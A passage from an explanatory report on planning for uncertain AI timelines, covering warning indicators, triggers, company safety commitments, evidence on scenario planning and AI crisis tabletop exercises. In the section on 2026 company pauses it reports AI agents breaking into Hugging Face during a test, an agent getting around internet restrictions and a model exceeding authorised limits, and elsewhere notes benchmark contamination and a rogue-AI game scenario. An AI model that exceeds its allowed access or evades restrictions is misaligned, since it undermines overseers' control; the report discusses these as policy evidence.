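A good indicator changes early and has different values in different scenarios. It should also be able to change somebody's beliefs or, better, their choice of plan. Spending on data centres may rise in nearly every AI scenario over the next year, so the minister would learn little from another increase about which scenario she is in.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method called conditional trees for finding informative indicators. Interviewers ask an expert which event in the next few years would most change their forecast of a distant outcome. The expert estimates how likely the event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of mass dismissals by 2035, and a 25% chance that an AI will run a company's accounts department by 2028. They would raise their forecast of mass dismissals to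 50% if the AI does so, and lower it to 10% if not. These estimates are consistent, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. The interviewer can then split each branch again by asking about a later event.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The panel was small, and the study measured how much its members expected to change their minds, not whether the questions led to better decisions.

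An indicator is useful to a planner only if it could change the plan. In the earlier example, the minister should prefer the full retraining programme to the groundwork only if the chance of mass dismissals in 2031–2035 is above 48%. Suppose she can wait until the end of 2027 and still have either measure ready by the end of 2030. Before deciding, she could then know whether large employers have cut recruitment of junior office staff by a quarter. Assume such a cut happens in 70% of the futures with mass dismissals and 20% of those without.

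Ana, who started with a 30% probability of dismissals, puts the chance of seeing the cut at 35%. If she sees it, her probability of dismissals rises to 60%, and the full programme becomes worth 120 million more than the groundwork. On her forecast, the indicator is therefore worth 0.35 × 120 = 42 million, and the minister could justify paying up to that amount for the survey.

Ben started at 18%. The same cut would raise his probability to 43%, which is a large change but still below 48%. He would choose the groundwork whatever the survey found, so the survey is worth nothing on his forecast. If a better survey reduced false alarms from 20% to 10%, a cut would raise his probability to 61%, and that survey would be worth about 26 million. An indicator that surprises people can still be useless for a particular decision. Making it more reliable may help more than adding five new indicators.

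### Warning time must be longer than lead time

If W is the time between reaching the trigger and the event, the response is ready in time only when

W > D + L

where L is its lead time and D is the delay while somebody measures the indicator, publishes the result and makes a decision.

In the earlier example, AI's time horizon doubles every four months, and AI becomes able to complete 2,000-hour software projects with a 50% success rate. Under the rule, the trigger is the time horizon at which work on a response has to start.

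| Response | Lead time | Trigger with no delay | Trigger with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 6 months | 700 hours | 250 hours |
| Temporary payments | 24 months | 31 hours | 11 hours |
| Full government testing team | 30 months | 11 hours | 4 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so a government that has not yet started building its testing team is already past the trigger in either column. The emergency plan's triggers are far above 16 hours, the most that METR's old test suite could measure reliably, so the planner needs a different indicator, such as the longest real project a company has handed over to AI. Writing the plan now would be simpler, since it takes few resources.

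The speed of change also determines how often to check the indicators. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rises by less than 2 cm between the Environment Agency's five-yearly reviews, whereas an AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues' RAND review warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommends following several imperfect indicators continuously.

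When no indicator gives enough warning, the planner has to start the response without a trigger or shorten the response's lead time, for instance by drafting the law and choosing the contractors in advance.

### Triggers for different AI policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different kinds of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do, even if nobody is selling it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Government testers therefore need access before release and the skill to judge whether a new ability would help attackers more than defenders. The National Security Agency's December advice on encryption followed this pattern.

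Support for research, computing and training runs continuously and needs no trigger. Labour policy can respond to observed job losses, wages and productivity once the system for responding exists. Sarma and colleagues admit that this approach assumes the disruption takes years. If AI replaced a broad range of office work quickly, comparable new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help. The minister should therefore have a trigger for switching from retraining to income support.

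They list five things to monitor, each of which bears on something experts dispute:

| Indicator | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods are enough for AGI |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How long economic change takes after the capability exists |
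| Cost of training runs, and what the extra computing achieves | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

The list is sensible, but its status reports were soon out of date. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to METR's August investigation. In September, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared its hardest tier saturated. A table like this needs someone responsible for updating it.

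Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute what they mean when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

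One proposed trigger for reassessment is AI that completes weeks-long software projects without help. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second shows how hard it is to write a clear threshold. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, a figure based partly on ratings by its own models. An official relying on the code figure could conclude that the world had passed 50% months earlier, while one relying on the research figure could conclude that it was only about halfway to that threshold.

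The warning is right about expensive and irreversible measures. Cheap, reversible ones can be automatic, like the family's decision to order a ground-floor bathroom when the mother's walking speed drops. A review is better for expensive and irreversible measures, but it can easily lead only to another review. A government can prevent this by having the prepared action go ahead by default unless a named minister stops it and publishes the reasons.

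### How company commitments fared in 2026

AI companies have written triggers, often called "if-then" commitments. The company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, it will have specific safeguards in place before it continues. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But competitors are closest when the race is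 most intense, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which let outsiders see what the company is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

In February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was "Critical", the next and highest level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

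The threshold clearly had some effect, because OpenAI gave its own flagship product an alarming label and restricted it. However, OpenAI had already relaxed its rule for models that reach "Critical" risk. Its first framework, in 2023, allowed further development only if safeguards brought the risk down to "High" or below. The 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to continue developing a Critical model if it had safeguards during development that OpenAI itself judged sufficient.

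Both companies did pause some work in 2026, mostly after accidents. In August, following the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet access restrictions. OpenAI then paused most work involving tool use on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

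These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work, at least briefly, even in a competitive market. They are weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because in most cases something had already gone wrong. The conditions for restarting were also vague. For example, OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

### What weakens a commitment, and what protects it

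A company that has promised to slow down when its model reaches a threshold has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't reached it, because slowing down would usually lose the company money. The company also usually runs the tests and knows the most about the model. Even published test scores can mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on a well-known exam 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. The version of a model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed learned this only when OpenAI announced its results.

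Independent testing is the obvious protection. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to the news agency ANI. But access alone is not enough, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report this autumn showed. The evaluators should be free to publish whether the company has reached a threshold, even if the supporting data stay secret.

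Separating the threshold from the decision about what to do also helps. The Environment Agency keeps the heights of its walls fixed and changes only the dates. An AI company could likewise allow changes to its thresholds only for models it has not yet begun to train. It could still correct a badly chosen threshold, but could not relax one just as a model was about to cross it.

Some commitments need legal force. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences along the Thames (39% by length), and the rest belong to councils, companies and other landowners. In London, an 1879 law allows the agency to repair a neglected wall and recover the cost from the owner. Elsewhere, it has no express power to make owners do the work. Most promises by AI companies also lack an express legal means of enforcement. A law that applied the same threshold to every developer would also weaken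 the argument that pausing only helps a rival, at least when the rival is in the same country.

No safeguard helps if the response is too slow. OpenAI went from its first "High" designation for cyber risk to its first "Critical" one in about seven months. In the earlier example, a government needed 24 months just to pass a law giving its inspectors access to AI models. If it had started at the first designation, the second would have come about 17 months before the law passed. A government can narrow that gap by passing the general powers first and letting a regulator set the thresholds later, when the regulator knows more about what the models can do.

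## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

A team can spend several months building scenarios, testing plans against them and choosing indicators, and nobody can promise the labour minister that she will then decide better than she would after an ordinary budget meeting. A few experiments have found that scenarios change people's opinions, but the researchers mostly measured those opinions within a session and did not follow the results for years. Companies' success stories cover longer periods, but it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of everything else the companies did.

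### Experiments with students

Scenarios might improve decisions by making people less overconfident. The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993. MBA students chose a business question, such as a firm's future market share, and gave an estimate with a range around it. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker thinks the method counters one bias with another, because detailed stories make other futures seem likelier than they are, which weakens people's excessive faith in their own forecast.

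Three years later, the psychologists Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. They asked undergraduates for long-range forecasts of quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group and his students knew more about their questions. Neither experiment shows whether the forecasts became more accurate, and a wider range is an improvement only if the first one was too narrow.

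Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. For example, a minister may prefer a programme that "saves 400 of 1,000 jobs" to one that "loses 600 of 1,000". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The comparison with other tools is useful because any structured exercise might improve decisions. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people may feel better about a decision simply because they spent time on it.

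The experiment in *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Imagining several futures helped them switch, mainly by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. Planners need a similar ability when the timing is disputed, because they have to change the plan as evidence comes in. But because switching was the right move in this game, the experiment doesn't show whether scenarios help people judge when to switch. A minister might, for example, wrongly drop a sound five-year reform after one surprising AI result.

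### Experts judging real investments

In their literature review, Phadnis and colleagues found only those first three experiments, all of them with students. They then ran three workshops at American transport agencies, where invited experts judged investments the agencies were considering, including roads, railways and ports.

Before the workshop, each expert considered a 30-year horizon and said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the same questions again. After lunch, they saw all the scenarios and answered a third time.

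At an ocean port, the experts changed 71% of their judgements after the morning session, counting changes in confidence as well as in recommendation. When the group considered an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. When the group considered an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Of the 288 changed judgements, about 20 more moved towards the group's view than would have at the overall rates.

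The scenario therefore seems to have had a modest effect. Many of the other changes may have come from talking to colleagues or from answering the same question twice. The researchers could not measure this because the agencies needed every expert's advice, which left nobody for a control group. The experts' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so some of the result may only show that they answered consistently within one morning.

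Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts less confident. Their average confidence at the port was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% at the end. Experts who had been completely certain of a judgement changed it after the morning session only 37% of the time. Perhaps the scenarios did not influence the most overconfident experts, or the experts who were certain had good reasons to be.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the result most relevant to disputed dates. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, the experts chose among four ways of investing, which ranged from funding specific projects to setting money aside without naming a project.

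| Investment strategy | Before | After seeing all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Money for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

A shift of 15 percentage points away from fixed projects is large for one day's work. But the 351 answers came from only 27 people, and the statistical test treated every answer as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The experts also read in the questionnaire how flexible each option was, which may have suggested what the researchers were interested in.

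Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that the experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell uses them continually. They also don't know how long the effects last. Someone would have to return to the agencies years later to find out whether they built anything different and whether it was better.

If one scenario can pull experts towards the investments that suit it, as the morning result suggests, whoever chooses that scenario can influence the decision. A minister who sees only the scenario with AI arriving in 2028 will probably favour quick measures. Bias can also enter earlier, while people are developing the scenarios. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes lab and field studies in which researchers gave managers, executives and postgraduates real but one-sided views of the business environment.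 These views could dramatically change the scenarios the participants developed. An AI workshop that opens with a talk by someone who expects AGI next year may therefore produce different scenarios from one that opens with a sceptic. The organiser can invite both speakers, or split the participants into two groups and compare their scenarios.

### What happened at Shell

The most famous success story is Shell's preparation for the oil shock of October 1973. The account comes largely from Pierre Wack, who led the work. *Methods for Building Scenarios* reports that he wrote his two award-winning *Harvard Business Review* articles as a visiting professor, after retiring from Shell.

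In Wack's account, his team asked what each oil-producing country wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground and let the price rise. In 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors two families of scenarios, one with a supply crisis and one with a calm market. The calm market required several unlikely things at once, including large new discoveries and producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted. The planners called one version the "three-miracle" scenario, and meant it to convince the directors that the future they expected was far-fetched.

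Shell's former planners say the clearest change came in refining. Shell held back on building new crude distillation plants sooner than its rivals, and invested in equipment that turns heavy oil into more valuable fuels. In the popular account, scenarios then helped Shell rise from one of the weakest big oil companies to one of the strongest.

Several facts cast doubt on how much credit the scenarios deserve. The main accounts come from people who helped create the method, some of whom later sold it as consultants. McKiernan (2016), in *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience*, describes "varying success levels" inside Shell before its senior planners promoted scenarios elsewhere. Other people also saw the crisis coming, including James Akins, an American diplomat who warned of it in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

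Shell would have gained from the rise in oil prices even without scenarios. The Brent field in the North Sea, which it had discovered with Esso in 1971, became far more valuable when prices rose. Expecting expensive oil also did not protect the company from bad investments. In 1973 it took a half share in an American nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it.

The scenarios may still have been useful. The refining decision is plausible evidence in their favour because it was specific and followed from what the planners had said. The best evidence would be minutes or budgets from before October 1973 that record managers changing a decision and giving the scenarios as their reason.

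*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a more recent example. A scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, led managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The article treats this as an anecdote, and UPS might have made the same investment anyway. The article also describes evidence about scenario planning's effect on executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent".

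### Why successful companies prove little

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared companies that used scenarios with companies that didn't, and found that the users grew faster and were more profitable. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may simply be more likely to practise scenario planning.

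An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose there are 100 large companies, of which 60 use scenarios, and 100 small ones, of which 20 do. In a recession, 80% of the large companies and 50% of the small ones survive, whether or not they use scenarios. Of the 80 companies with scenarios, 58 survive, or 73%. Of the 120 without, 72 survive, or 60%. The survival rate is about 13 percentage points higher for companies with scenarios, although the scenarios made no difference.

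Comparing companies of the same size would solve the problem in this example, but real companies also differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as how willing managers are to hear bad news. A fairer test would assign the method at random. A ministry with 40 regional offices could ask 20 randomly chosen offices to use scenarios for next year's training plans, leave the other 20 to plan as usual, and compare how many places go unfilled. Such a test would still take several years and would provide little evidence about a rare event such as AGI.

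Checking a scenario against events, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded *AI 2027*, also does not show whether the scenario helped any reader make a better decision. A scenario that never happens may still have led someone to fix a real weakness.

The minister can justify a cheap exercise without proof that it works. If it costs 200,000, it pays for itself by cutting the chance of a 100 million mistake by 0.2 percentage points. That must be a net reduction, because an exercise can also lead her to make a mistake, for instance by making one scenario too vivid. Nobody has measured well how often exercises prevent mistakes or cause them. I think the evidence supports a short exercise for a large decision, but not a permanent scenario department whose work never affects a budget.

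### Role-playing an AI crisis

Some organisations have people act out a scenario instead of reading it. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. A 2024 review, based on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years, described recurring patterns, including destabilising races, cyberattacks, and international agreements that were hard to maintain. But the game is designed to simulate a race, so players' racing is weak evidence that real governments will race.

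RAND runs shorter games about AI crises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. In autumn 2025 RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain how a session works:

1. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without any preparation. They play senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
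2. An expert briefs them on a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles, water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president.
3. The story jumps ahead a week. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading around the world. The players revise their advice.
4. At the end, they look back at their first response. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

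Note-takers record the questions the players could not answer and the capabilities and plans they wished they had.

In all four sessions of this scenario, players wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. They would prepare for a conflict if China was responsible, but would need China's help against a rogue AI. They also wanted a way to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

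Other scenarios produced different priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. Over six sessions, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to verify technical claims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

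### Are the patterns about the world or about the game?

In each of these games, players asked for what the scenario lacked. The first game hides the attacker's identity, the second leaves a company's claim unverified, and the third begins with an outbreak that nobody prevented. The requests may still be sensible, but because the four sessions used nearly the same script, they are not four independent pieces of evidence that governments lack the right tools. Smith and colleagues plan a better test, in which some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. If those players still struggle to choose a response, identifying the attacker was not the main problem.

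The choice of players also affects the results. Of the 50 participants in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. Nearly all the others were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. RAND invited people partly because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so they may take an AI crisis more seriously than the officials who would be in charge during a real one.

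RAND has since involved more serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government. Officials in such a game may discover that none of them knows who can order a data centre to disconnect. That gap would be real even if the scenario were unrealistic, and outside analysts would be less likely to know whether it exists.

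The organisers make limited claims for the games. Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view and say their list of capabilities is incomplete. They want many more sessions of a given scenario before they judge which policies are best. They also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, and their note-takers recorded needs that players only implied, which leaves room for interpretation.

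The games are also of limited use for planning around a disputed date. The Robot Insurgency scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today. This avoids arguments about timelines, but it means the game tests only whether the government is ready for an early crisis. A ministry that relied on such games alone would never ask whether a programme begun now would still be useful in 2045. It could also run the same crisis set 15 years from now, with different leading companies and a stronger Chinese chip industry, and compare what players needed in each version.

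### A reviewer's checklist

An auditor or a member of parliament cannot wait until 2045 to judge a scenario exercise. They can ask for four things now:

1. **A recorded decision that changed.** The file should show what the minister intended to do before the exercise, what she chose afterwards and why. Participants' satisfaction is not enough, because people can enjoy a workshop that has no effect on the budget. An exercise that confirms the original plan can still be worthwhile if the record shows which failures the team looked for. If five exercises in a row change nothing, the ministry should probably stop paying for them.
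2. **A scenario that the sponsor disliked.** Wack's team showed Shell's directors that their expected future needed several miracles. The reviewer can ask which scenario the minister or her senior staff objected to, and compare the first draft with the final version to see whether anyone softened it. If nobody objected to anything, the set was probably too comfortable.
3. **Stated probabilities, or a reason for giving none.** If the planners give probabilities, the reviewer should see each person's estimates from before and after the exercise. "The experts disagree" is a poor reason for leaving probabilities out, because a range can show the disagreement. A better reason is that the recommended plan is the best choice across the whole range.
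4. **A date for review.** The file should name the person responsible, the indicators they will check and the decision they can reopen. The British government took three years to replace its AI scenarios, but the minister's retraining programme needs a review about every six months, with the first one early enough to change the next budget.
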